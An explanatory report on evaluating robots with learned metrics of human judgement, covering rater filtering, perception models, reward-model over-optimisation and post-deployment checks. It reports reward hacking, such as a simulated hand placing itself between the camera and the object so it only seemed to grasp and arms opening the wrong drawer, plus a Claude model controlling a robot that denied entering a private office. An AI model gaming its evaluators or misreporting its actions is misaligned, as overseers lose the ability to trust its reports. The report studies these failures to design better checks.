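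The filter is meant to keep careless raters' errors out of the training data, since few trips other than the control trips had enough ratings to average. But it can also remove people who really do disagree with the group. Suppose five clips of a hospital robot, ordered from fastest delivery to slowest, have average scores of 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2 out of 10. The wheelchair user, who has to get out of the robot's way, gives them 2, 3, 5, 3 and 2, and gives the same scores a week later. Her kappa with the average is 0.03, below the cut-off of 0.2, so the filter would remove her even though she is perfectly consistent. The cut-off for agreeing with oneself was only 0.1, so the filter allowed more inconsistency than disagreement with the group.

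Removing dissenters also makes the metric look better, because the test ratings come from the same 22 people. The 0.80 correlation is with raters chosen partly for agreeing with one another, and SN26 would probably correlate less well with the ratings of an unfiltered panel. A team that keeps consistent dissenters could report the model's error separately for different groups. The SN26 dataset records raters' age, gender and country, but not whether they use a wheelchair or have worked with robots.

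The recordings also cover a limited range of situations. They show indoor areas with sides of 6 to 10 m, so a corridor 2.4 m wide is outside the range. In every trip the robot's task is to go to a place, never to guide or follow someone. Raters also saw everything from overhead, and Agrawal and colleagues found that robots seem less disturbing from that view than up close. The researchers suggest training robots to score well on a metric like SN26, but did not try it.

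### Predicting opinion during the encounter

SN26 scores a trip as an onlooker would, but only after it ends. A robot that could tell what the person beside it thought of it could change its behaviour during the trip. To study this, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues collected the SEAN Together dataset for *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023). Sixty people in virtual reality followed a robot through a warehouse. The robot sometimes drove efficiently to its destination, sometimes spun on the spot and sometimes went the wrong way. The simulation paused repeatedly so that people could rate, from 1 to 5, how competent and surprising the robot had been and how clear its intentions were. This produced nearly 3,000 sets of ratings, each paired with the preceding eight seconds of movement, gaze and facial expressions.

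The researchers first tested how well other people could guess these ratings. A hundred online participants saw a plot of the movements, an animation of the follower's face, or both. With both, they guessed the exact competence rating 42% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. With the face alone, they did no better than chance. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right 52% of the time. So even a good model may be unable to predict exact ratings reliably.

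Telling low ratings from the rest was easier than predicting exact ratings. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. For people whose data the models had not seen, the average F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.25 for exact ratings. The researchers then took a real robot to two busy indoor spaces at Yale University, where 45 passers-by agreed to follow it. A model trained only on the virtual reality data reached an F1 of 0.56 for competence, and one trained on the real encounters reached 0.61, with large differences from person to person.

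Spinning and driving the wrong way are obvious faults. A robot could use a model that detects them to decide when to apologise or ask for help, but the model may be no use for choosing between two controllers that both reach the goal, such as A and B in the hospital.

The follow-up study *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to the problem of dissent. The researchers gave language models a few examples of movements with ratings, written out as text, and had them predict whether a new rating would be high or low. They enlarged the real-world data to 404 encounters with 69 people. With eight examples from other people, Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted competence ratings correctly 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When four of the eight examples came from the person whose rating it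 was predicting, accuracy rose to 76%. With 68 examples, accuracy was 79% when four came from that person and 72% when none did.

People differ in ways that a model can learn from a handful of their ratings, so a designer doesn't have to treat those differences as noise. This works for a nurse who meets the robot every day, but not for a visitor who passes it once, because the visitor has given no earlier ratings.

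Ratings are scarce in all of this work. Tsoi, Munje and colleagues (2026), in *STARS*, point out that existing datasets are small and use different robots, sensors and questions. Without using ratings, they first train a network to compress and reconstruct recordings of how people and robots move around one another. They then freeze the network and use the ratings only to fit a linear predictor on top of it. They report results competitive with other methods on SEAN Together.

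### Changing the robot's behaviour to improve the rating

A model that predicts low ratings does not necessarily show how to raise them, because a measure can rise with people's ratings without causing the increase. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) therefore built a causal model, in which arrows show which variables the researchers believe influence others.

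In their model, perceived competence depends on four things: the robot's initial angle to its goal, how that angle changes over eight seconds, how much the robot turns in total, and how its distance to the goal changes. The researchers specified the model's dependencies by hand and used SEAN Together to estimate the probabilities. To keep this manageable, they sorted the values of each variable into a few typical patterns, such as "moves steadily closer". The model estimates P(high competence | pattern) from how people rated robots that moved that way.

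If the probability is low, a program searches for a better movement. It changes one variable by one step at a time and stops at the first combination with a probability above 0.9. It uses only combinations that occur more than five times in the data. Without this limit, many estimates would be based on one or two ratings, because the four variables have 4, 4, 11 and 10 patterns, which make 1,760 possible combinations for fewer than 3,000 samples.

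The model predicted ratings slightly better than the random forest, with F1 scores of 0.78 versus 0.73 for competence and 0.75 versus 0.71 for clear intentions. The researchers then tested the new movements on 80 online participants. Each watched ten original clips from above and ten in which the robot followed the movement the program had found, and judged how competent the robot would have seemed to its follower.

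| Original clips | Original rating (1–5) | Rating after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model correctly predicted low competence | 1.96 | 3.59 |
| Model wrongly predicted low competence | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The first result was a rise of 1.6 points out of a possible 4. Diehl and colleagues describe it as an 83% improvement, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. The gain is large, and even the clips that the model had misjudged improved. But many of the originals probably showed a robot spinning or leaving its route on purpose, and most sensible driving would look better than that. The study had no third set of clips in which an ordinary planner drove to the goal, so it can't show how much the causal model added. The recorded follower also couldn't react to the new movement. One of the 20 new movements sent the robot towards a wall, because the model has no information about walls.

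*Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing comparison by running a simplified version of the model on a real robot. The robot's standard navigation software drove it along corridors. When predicted competence fell below 0.5, the causal model took over for a second at a time. Each version made ten trips of each type.

| Type of trip | Share of time stopped, standard | Share of time stopped, with causal model | Predicted competence, standard | Predicted competence, with causal model |
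|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1% | 6% | 93% | 81% |
| Corner | 47% | 11% | 25% | 65% |
| Obstacle | 12% | 8% | 74% | 88% |

The causal model helped the robot around obstacles. At corners the robot stopped less but took less direct routes, and on straight stretches the robot did worse. It sometimes drove close to walls or towards them. The time spent stopped is useful evidence, but the predicted competence is weaker evidence because the model that chose the movements also scored them.

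The researchers themselves also labelled 57 short stretches of driving as competent or not. Kappa between the model's predictions and their labels was 0.88 at the best of five thresholds and 0.23 at the strictest. Nobody who met the robot in the corridor rated it, so it is still unknown whether people there would have preferred the adjusted version.

### Predicting experts' grades for robot arms

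In *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on experts' grades of robots handling objects. They collected more than 13,000 attempts at over 150 tasks, including 2,800 failures. People operated the arms remotely in some attempts, and learned controllers did in others. Ten experts graded a subset of over 6,000 attempts from 1 to 10 for task completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency, without considering which controller was used. The experts agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between one expert's grades and those of the rest.

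Before training the model, the researchers tested how far simpler scores agreed with the experts' average.

| Score | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.53 |
| Formula with weights chosen by hand | 0.78 |
| Same formula with weights fitted to experts' rankings | 0.90 |

The formula is a weighted average of measures such as smoothness and speed, with penalties for collisions and failure. A search program adjusted the weights and penalties until the formula ranked attempts in nearly the same order as the experts did. The researchers fitted the weights on one set of attempts and tested them on another, a comparison missing from the SN26 paper. The fitted formula agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with one another. The 0.78 for the hand-weighted formula is less certain. The paper describes a baseline in much the same way, but that baseline has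 a correlation of only 0.36 with the fitted formula, which is too low for the baseline and the hand-weighted formula to be the same score on the same attempts.

The researchers' model, AutoEval, is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It predicts the grade from video frames and a short summary of how the joints moved. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.81, lower than the fitted formula's. But the formula requires data on whether the task succeeded and whether anything collided, while AutoEval has to infer this from the video. On 50 attempts with unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar arms, AutoEval's correlation fell to 0.71. A general vision-language model that was not trained on the grades scored close to zero.

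Liu and colleagues then used AutoEval to compare five controllers over 100 attempts each. RDT succeeded more often than ACT (56% against 40%) but received a lower average score from AutoEval (2.4 against 3.7 out of 10). The researchers attribute this to clumsy successes with retries and collisions. That may be right, but RDT's successes would have to be very clumsy, averaging at most 3.6 if AutoEval gave each failure at least 1 point. No expert graded these attempts, so it is also possible that AutoEval underrates RDT. Having experts grade 20 or 30 of the successful attempts would help show whether it does.

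### Choosing between a model, a formula and a survey

A learned metric is most useful when a team is comparing many versions of a robot, the places and jobs are like those in the training data, and the right behaviour depends on the job. Averaging over many trips reduces the metric's random errors, but not errors that favour one style of driving.

A formula is better for limits that every robot must meet, such as a maximum speed near people, because anyone can check the calculation and see why a robot failed. It is also the only one of the three that a team can use before it has any ratings. Once a few experts have ranked some trips, the team can fit the formula's weights to their rankings, as Liu and colleagues did. Fitting a handful of weights takes far less data than training a neural network, and people can inspect the weights and argue about them.

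A team needs a new survey when the robot, the place or the people differ from those in the model's training data, or when it wants to know what a minority thinks. A new survey is also the safest basis for a final choice between the best few controllers.

A small survey is enough to check a learned metric in a new building. If SN26's linear correlation with people's ratings there were still 0.80, 95% of samples of 50 rated trips would give a correlation between about 0.67 and 0.88, so a result of 0.4 would be a clear warning. The sample should include some trips that the model scored very highly. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot at work could ask the person beside it for a rating whenever the model predicts a poor one. That would catch false alarms, but the robot would also need to ask occasionally when the prediction is good, to find cases where it annoys someone and the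 model misses it.

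## Testing how a metric built on human judgement can be fooled

A learned metric can be wrong because the model mispredicts what raters would say or because the raters misjudge the robot. Human approval is only a proxy for how well the robot behaved, because people can only judge what they see, notice and understand. New ratings can expose the model's mistakes, but new raters will repeat the old raters' mistakes if they see the same thing.

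### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example from research with DeepMind. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and judged which came closer to the goal. The training software fitted a reward function to these judgements, trained the robot on that reward and then showed the person new clips to compare. About 900 judgements, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach a robot to do a backflip.

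Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object instead. The raters could not judge depth in the image, so the robot appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

Training favoured whatever raters preferred, and they preferred clips in which the object seemed to be in the hand. More ratings of clips from the same camera would only have confirmed the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes the method, reports that raters compared clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds over each answer. In clips that short, a rater may never see whether the object rises with the hand.

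Christiano and colleagues also found that collecting ratings throughout training keeps the robot from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. If the learned reward is too high for some new behaviour, raters soon see that behaviour and mark it down. This safeguard failed with the robot hand because the raters themselves were mistaken.

### Over-optimising a model of human judgement

When a team trains a robot on a learned metric, the metric's score can keep rising after people stop seeing any improvement. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The theory of proxy failure predicts it under some conditions, with the robot's actual performance rising and then falling as the score climbs.

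Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimisation can fool a metric trained on preference judgements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of language models. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The "true" score in their experiment is therefore the output of this model. The gold model chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

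The gold score first rose and then fell. One of their methods was best-of-n, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest. The gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d is how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's normal output, α is the initial benefit per unit of d, and β is how quickly that benefit shrinks as d grows. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

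| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Smaller models trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores and showed less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they barely beat guessing. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the best achievable gold score.

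Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended this work with a formula that includes the amount of preference data. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Their judge was also a model, this time with 70 billion parameters. Both experiments show how a learned metric diverges from its raters' judgements, but neither could detect raters who are wrong about what they see.

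### Robots trained on learned judges

In simulation, researchers can check a judge's scores against what the robot physically did, without relying on people or another model to establish what happened. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on an assembly task. Its only reward came from a vision-language model that classified camera images as showing success or failure. Over five training runs the reward increased, but the robot never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for instance while the robot was still picking up the part.

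To reduce these false verdicts, the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions before training. They took 3 to 10 demonstrations and cut each one off at every possible point, which produced many clips of unfinished work. A second model then proposed new wordings, and the software kept a wording if it increased

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

The small weight makes false passes lower the score far more than false fails. An instruction that rejects everything therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search can get stuck on it, so the researchers repeated the search from several starting points and kept the best result. Robots learned better with the new instructions in several simulated tasks, and a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot.

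*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that is harder to notice than a robot that never succeeds, because the robot also gets better at its task. The researchers trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used two published reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, which score a run from camera images and a written instruction. For comparison, they trained the arm on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened.

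| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training on either reward model made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common. The controllers behaved similarly on a real arm, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

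Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained controller's runs, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. These cases made up about 17% of the failures. In the rest, the arm mostly achieved little, and Robometer scored the success higher about 91% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85, so it hid Robometer's poor performance on wrong-drawer failures.

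The scores also explain why both outcomes grew. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. Suppose training increases the reward but also penalises the controller for straying from its original behaviour. In theory, the best controller then produces each run with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(score/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. As a rough illustration, give every run the average score of its kind, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures, and set β to 0.5. Successes then grow from 17% to 30% of runs, wrong-drawer failures grow from 14% to 23%, and the remaining failures shrink from 69% to 47%. Robometer doesn't need to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. It only needs to prefer it to the average run.

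Strong optimisation can also reduce success if the wrong-drawer runs have the highest scores. This happened in a more restricted version of the experiment, in which the software chose among 24 fixed variations of the controller's behaviour.

*RoboReward*, which introduced the second reward model, found that across three simulated tasks, reward models that scored held-out runs more accurately also produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. This more favourable result is compatible with the drawer experiment, where success also rose. Accuracy helps to predict whether a robot will learn its task, but it may not reveal a particular kind of failure that grows at the same time. Neither reward model is purely a record of human approval. In RoboReward's case, software generated many of the training examples by changing the instructions or cutting recordings short.

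### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a test that a team can run before training. The team runs the untrained controller, sorts the runs by outcome, and scores them with the proposed reward. If a harmful kind of failure scores higher on average than the runs it could replace, training will probably make that failure more common.

The runs that a failure could replace depend on the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other run. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube but tended to choose between two cubes by their position, so wrong stacks could replace correct ones. The researchers tried three arrangements and predicted trouble in one. Training on Robometer increased wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

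The test correctly predicted the results of all nine of their comparisons, seven of them before training. The test takes 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training, so people can label the runs by watching videos. The main limitation is that somebody has to think of the failure first. A team that sorts runs only into successes and failures would not find the wrong drawer. The evidence also comes from only two tasks.

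The researchers fixed the reward by editing the scene. After each simulated run, the software returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its original position, redraws the images and has Robometer score them, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing. With this reward, the arm opened the right drawer in 31.3% of runs and failed by opening the wrong one in 16.0%. These results were about as good as those from training on the simulator's record. The fix needs no human labels but requires a simulator, and it would be unsuitable where moving other objects matters, such as when a robot knocks over a glass on its way to a plate.

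Another quick test is to reword the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines reward models that give the same recording contradictory scores when someone paraphrases the instruction. If a model scores one recording very differently for "open the middle drawer" and "pull out the drawer in the middle", the difference can't come from what the robot did.

### Automatic judges of finished runs

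Teams also use language models to rate robots without training them on human ratings. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that plays the robot's part in a conversation can tell how the other person felt. Five models read translated transcripts of 25 older adults talking with a robot in Swedish, then answered the same questions as the participants, reworded to ask how the person had seemed.

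The models' ratings of enjoyment correlated with people's own ratings at 0.46 to 0.72. The researchers calculated comfort by reversing the answers to a question about how strange the conversation felt, and the correlations for comfort ranged from −0.44 to −0.67. The models' answers changed very little when the questions were repeated, so repeating them would not have revealed a problem.

The negative correlations are puzzling, because a model that simply couldn't detect strangeness should have a correlation near zero. The researchers suggest that models mistake curiosity about the robot for comfort. But in a further test with invented conversations ranging from happy to hostile, the ratings on this question came out in exactly the reverse of the expected order. Taken literally, the models rated people in hostile conversations as the most at ease. A mistake in reversing the scale would produce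 the same result, so the size of these correlations should be treated with caution.

A small live pilot avoids this difficulty because it compares the strangeness ratings directly. Four members of the laboratory talked with a Nao humanoid that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the person and the model both gave ratings after every turn. As one participant's conversation moved on to consciousness and souls, their strangeness rating rose from 2 to 5, while the model's stayed at 2. Afterwards the participant gave 5 and the model 1. The gap was similar for another participant. By contrast, when a third person said outright that they didn't want to talk to the robot, the model lowered its enjoyment rating from 4 to 2 and raised its strangeness rating from 1 to 3.

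Four people are too few to show how often this happens, and newer models may do better. Still, it is plausible that the model picked up what people said but missed what they kept to themselves. That is a serious weakness in a model used to judge corridor robots, because pedestrians rarely say anything.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) studied judges that pass or fail software agents on tasks such as customer service. They argue that wrongly passing an agent matters more than wrongly failing one, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail usually leads only to another attempt. An agent can describe its plan well and politely confirm a booking that never went through.

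The paper's generic judge had a false-pass rate of 17.3%, compared with 11.5% for a judge using a rubric developed from runs with known outcomes. This is a reduction of one third, not roughly half as the paper states, and it reflects a difference of only three runs. The two judges' overall agreement with the true outcomes did not differ significantly. The study is therefore better evidence that judges pass failed runs than that the new rubric fixes the problem.

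False passes also distort comparisons. If a judge passes every successful run and 17.3% of failed ones, a controller that succeeds half the time would score 59%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time would score 34%. The weaker controller gains more because it has more failures that the judge could pass, so the difference shrinks from 30 points to 25. If its failures also look more convincing, the ranking can reverse.

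### When the robot reports on itself

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) compared how language models behave in written scenarios with how they behave when controlling a simulated robot. They tested the five latest generally available Claude models in the same six everyday situations both ways. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

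These experiments show that a written test can substantially overestimate how safely a model will control a robot. A model may know that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still fail to recognise the knife or the toddler through a camera. The researchers designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the figures are not estimates of how often robots would fail in these ways in the real world.

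The office case shows the risk of scoring a robot on its own report. If a hospital counted privacy violations by asking the robot where it had been, it would have recorded none in those 62 runs. Training on that count would make the problem worse, because a robot could improve its score by denying more violations. Comparing a position log with the floor plan would show where the robot had been. The robot's report is still worth collecting, because the share of runs in which it contradicts the log is a useful measure of honesty.

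### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

A team should start by watching the highest-scoring runs from beginning to end, because runs that fool a metric tend to score high, as the wrong-drawer runs did. If one in ten of the top-scoring runs is a fake success, watching 20 of them gives an 88% chance of seeing at least one.

The team should then change what raters see. For a grasp, raters should get a second camera angle and a few more seconds of video, so that they can see whether the object leaves the table. For a robot delivering medicine along a corridor, they should see the view of the nearest pedestrian, who may find the robot more disturbing than it looks from above, and be told whether the medicine arrived. Asking for a rating both before and after revealing the outcome also helps. If many ratings drop sharply, raters were approving of how the robot's behaviour looked.

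Next, the team needs raters and measures that played no part in building the robot. The raters should be people whose ratings did not train the metric, unlike the raters in SN26's test. The measures should cover things the metric leaves out, such as how long the robot blocks doorways.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make the theoretical case for such reserves. They propose testing a model on requirements it has not seen, in addition to the usual test on unseen examples. Each requirement has its own measure of loss, set of situations and threshold for what is acceptable. A self-driving car could have one requirement for driving like a person on ordinary roads and another for avoiding rare hazards. Once the car meets the first threshold, doing even better on ordinary roads can't make up for hitting something.

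They define the violation of a requirement as max(0, loss − threshold)², and the misalignment gap as

G = average violation over all relevant requirements − average violation over the training requirements.

Suppose the delivery robot meets all its training requirements, so its average violation on them is zero. On a reserve measure, it blocks a doorway on 50% of trips, when the hospital allows 10%. That violation is (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16, and the training requirements missed it. A small gap between the training and reserve violations does not by itself show that the robot behaves well, because a robot that violates every requirement equally also has a gap of zero.

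With the simplest method in the paper, estimating G to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 newly drawn requirements and about 70,000 trials. The proof also assumes random draws from a collection that represents what people want, whereas a hospital would choose a handful of requirements itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that finding requirements that capture people's intentions remains an open problem. A few reserve measures can therefore expose a bad robot, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a robot is good. Once a team adjusts the robot to do better on a reserve measure, that measure has become part of the training and the team needs to replace it.

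The last and most expensive check is to compare gains on the metric with gains in new human ratings. Suppose the hospital trains its robot on a learned metric and has a new panel rate four saved versions of the robot. The numbers are invented, and the metric and the ratings both run from 0 to 1.

| Training steps | Metric's score | New panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1 million | 0.74 | 0.70 |
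| 3 million | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 10 million | 0.91 | 0.64 |

At first the panel confirms most of the metric's gain. Between 1 and 3 million steps, the panel confirms only a third of the gain, and after that the metric and the panel's judgement move in opposite directions. The hospital should install the version from 3 million steps or an earlier one.

The hospital's confidence in this conclusion depends on the number of ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and 50 different people rate each version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.04. The final drop of 0.09 is then probably real, but the hospital can't tell whether the version at 3 million steps is better than the one at 1 million.

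The comparison also helps locate the fault. If the metric rises and the panel's ratings don't, the model no longer matches its raters, and the team can retrain it on ratings of the newest behaviour. If both rise but the robot delivers no more boxes than before, or clears no more objects from the table, the raters are being misled. The team then has to change what it shows them, because more ratings of the same kind would only train the metric to predict their mistaken ratings more accurately.

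## Checking the metric after robots are deployed

A laboratory study compares a metric with ratings from a limited group of people, usually in one place and over a short time. After a hospital installs a robot, for example, nurses get used to it, new visitors keep seeing it for the first time, and engineers update its software. A metric that matched people's ratings at launch may no longer match them a year later, even if its formula hasn't changed.

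### How people and robots change each other

A robot's scores can improve simply because people learn how it moves. Francis and colleagues note that people adjust their expectations when they first meet a navigating robot, which can immediately improve measures such as time and efficiency. In an experiment they cite, a robot showed people in advance how it signals its intentions, which significantly reduced conflicts when people passed it in a hallway.

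Novelty is the effect of a robot being new to someone, such as curiosity or caution that soon fades. Habituation is when a reaction weakens as the experience repeats. Francis and colleagues expect people to behave differently on their hundredth encounter with a robot than on their tenth. However, some of their evidence comes from robots that ask favours or deliver information, and they call for more research on robots that move among people.

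Opinions can also get worse with experience. In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, the organiser of a petition against Chicago's delivery robots found them "kind of neat" at first. He changed his mind when he and his family had to dodge one on a walk. He is only one person, and a campaigner, but a survey after his first encounter would have counted him as a supporter.

The clearest warning about habituation comes from the robots that rarely hit their developers but collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned to keep clear. Francis and colleagues report several such cases but give no collision counts, and visitors may have differed from developers in other ways too, but the explanation is plausible and easy to express in numbers. If a person moves out of the way with probability a, and the robot avoids those who don't with probability b, then

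collisions per encounter = (1 − a) × (1 − b).

Suppose b, the probability that the robot avoids a person who keeps walking, is 0.9. If developers move aside in 99% of encounters, the robot hits someone once in 1,000 encounters. If visitors move aside in only 70%, it hits someone 30 times in 1,000. The controller is the same in both cases, so a team can't tell how good it is by counting collisions among developers. To estimate b, the team has to use only encounters in which the person kept walking, or run tests with a dummy that never moves aside.

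The same thing can happen in the hospital after launch. As nurses learn to press against the wall when the robot comes, the smallest gaps between it and them get larger and its trips get faster. The score then rises for a reason unrelated to the nurses' comfort, which is a causal Goodhart failure.

Participants in the symposium behind Francis and colleagues' paper also reported that people tolerated more of a robot's mistakes as they gained experience. Newcomers tolerated the least, researchers more, and the staff who managed the robots every day the most. Francis and colleagues add that a robot may be able to drive faster around people who know it, or closer to them. A team that tunes the robot to the tolerance of regular staff could make it worse for everyone else.

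### Completed deliveries and crowded sidewalks

Operators of sidewalk delivery robots can measure very different things from what bystanders care about. Serve Robotics (2026) reported that it had deployed 2,000 robots by the end of 2025 and completed 99.8% of deliveries. The two key metrics in its results were the average number of robots making deliveries each day (547 in the last quarter) and the hours they were available (6,676 a day). NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* gives a completion rate of 99.9% for the third quarter of 2026 and a 13% increase in robot speed. These figures all describe the service, as investors would expect, and none of them would change if pedestrians had to step into the road.

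According to CBS News, Serve and its competitor Coco say they also track safety issues and review video when someone reports one, and Chicago requires them to report injuries. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reports that city agencies say they are monitoring the robots' effects on safety, mobility and sidewalk use.

More than 4,600 people have signed the petition to pause delivery robots in Chicago, and its organiser says people's concerns include blocked sidewalks, collisions with infrastructure, and effects on pets and children, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. Robotics & Automation News (2025) describes a resident who stumbled over a robot, hit his eyelid on its safety flag and needed stitches. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* notes that a robot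 blocking the sidewalk is a particular problem for wheelchair users, who may not be able to go around it.

Some problems only appear when there are many robots. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco explains that an error made several robots change route at the same time as they left their station to start the day. They blocked the sidewalk before beginning work, so a completion rate would probably not include the incident. A laboratory trial with one robot would not have found the problem either.

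These complaints don't show how often robots cause trouble. People who sign a petition are not a random sample, and nobody has checked all the reports. The completion rates cover Serve's whole fleet, whereas the complaints concern two companies in one city. The number of encounters is also missing. Suppose 100 robots each pass 200 people a day. They would have 7.3 million encounters a year, so 1,000 reports in that year would be one per 7,300 encounters. But if only one affected person in 100 files a report, the robots caused a problem in one encounter out of 73.

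Local surveys and messages to an alderman's office may not represent what residents as a whole think of the robots. In a Chicago ward where the companies wanted to expand, an online survey got about 500 responses, and nearly 83% strongly disagreed with the plan, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*. The alderman of the ward where the robots were first tested told Axios that his office had received only a handful of questions. People with strong views are more likely to answer an open survey, and mildly annoyed people may never contact their alderman.

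Operators' safety figures also depend on what the operators choose to count. After one of its robots smashed into a glass bus shelter, Coco said it was the first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries, Government Technology reports. The figure is useful because it includes the distance travelled, but it covers only one rare type of accident and leaves out the times people had to step aside.

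### Robots that people welcomed

Other deployments have been better received. In Glendale, California, the city council approved a one-year pilot that allows two companies to run 30 delivery robots each. Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* reports that one council member said she loves the robots but wants companies to deal with breakdowns faster, and that a company representative said demand was twice as high as in Miami. The mayor and another member voted against the pilot. MyJoyOnline reports that the mayor had seen a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person. High demand shows that customers like the service, but customers order from indoors and may not be the people who share the sidewalk with the robots.

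People are sometimes happier with a robot than its faults would suggest. Francis and colleagues cite a long-term study of a socially assistive robot whose faults did not affect how well participants accepted it overall. An engineer who used the number of faults as a proxy for acceptance would have underestimated how well people accepted the robot. The result doesn't show that the robot helped its users, since people can accept a robot that doesn't improve their health or give them company.

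Axelsson and colleagues describe similarly mixed reactions to cleaning robots in homes. Users who treated the robot as a social being tended to adopt it faster and feel less stigma about relying on technology, neither of which a count of cleaned rooms would measure.

Researchers often measure engagement with conversational robots by counting turns or timing how long people talk, but these measures can include moments when the conversation has broken down. Axelsson and colleagues describe an elderly person in a rest home who told a robot about a holiday. The robot answered for about ten seconds and ended with a question about cultural landmarks. The person said "Huh?", ignored the question and changed the subject. The conversation continued, so its length and number of turns both increased. This single incident shows that such measures can go wrong, but not how often they do.

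Mutlu and Forlizzi observed people working with an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital. According to Axelsson and colleagues' summary of the study, people differed substantially in how they fitted the robot into their work. A delivery log would record two identical trips as equally successful, even if one helped a nurse and the other interrupted her. Observation can show that such differences exist, but we can't use a study of one hospital to predict what share of staff at another will be pleased with the robot. Lemaignan and colleagues point out that developers, operators and users judge the same robot by different expectations, so the operator's satisfaction is weak evidence of anyone else's.

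### Ways to find out what people experience

In an intercept study, interviewers question people who have just encountered a robot in public. This avoids the artificial conditions of a laboratory, and people can answer before they forget what happened. Agrawal and colleagues note that such studies have measured trust and acceptance but have not yet compared different ways of navigating. A hospital could make this comparison by running two controllers on alternate days. Interviewers should approach every tenth person who passes, for example, so that they don't pick people who look annoyed or have time to chat. They should also note the time of each interview so that engineers can find the encounter in the log.

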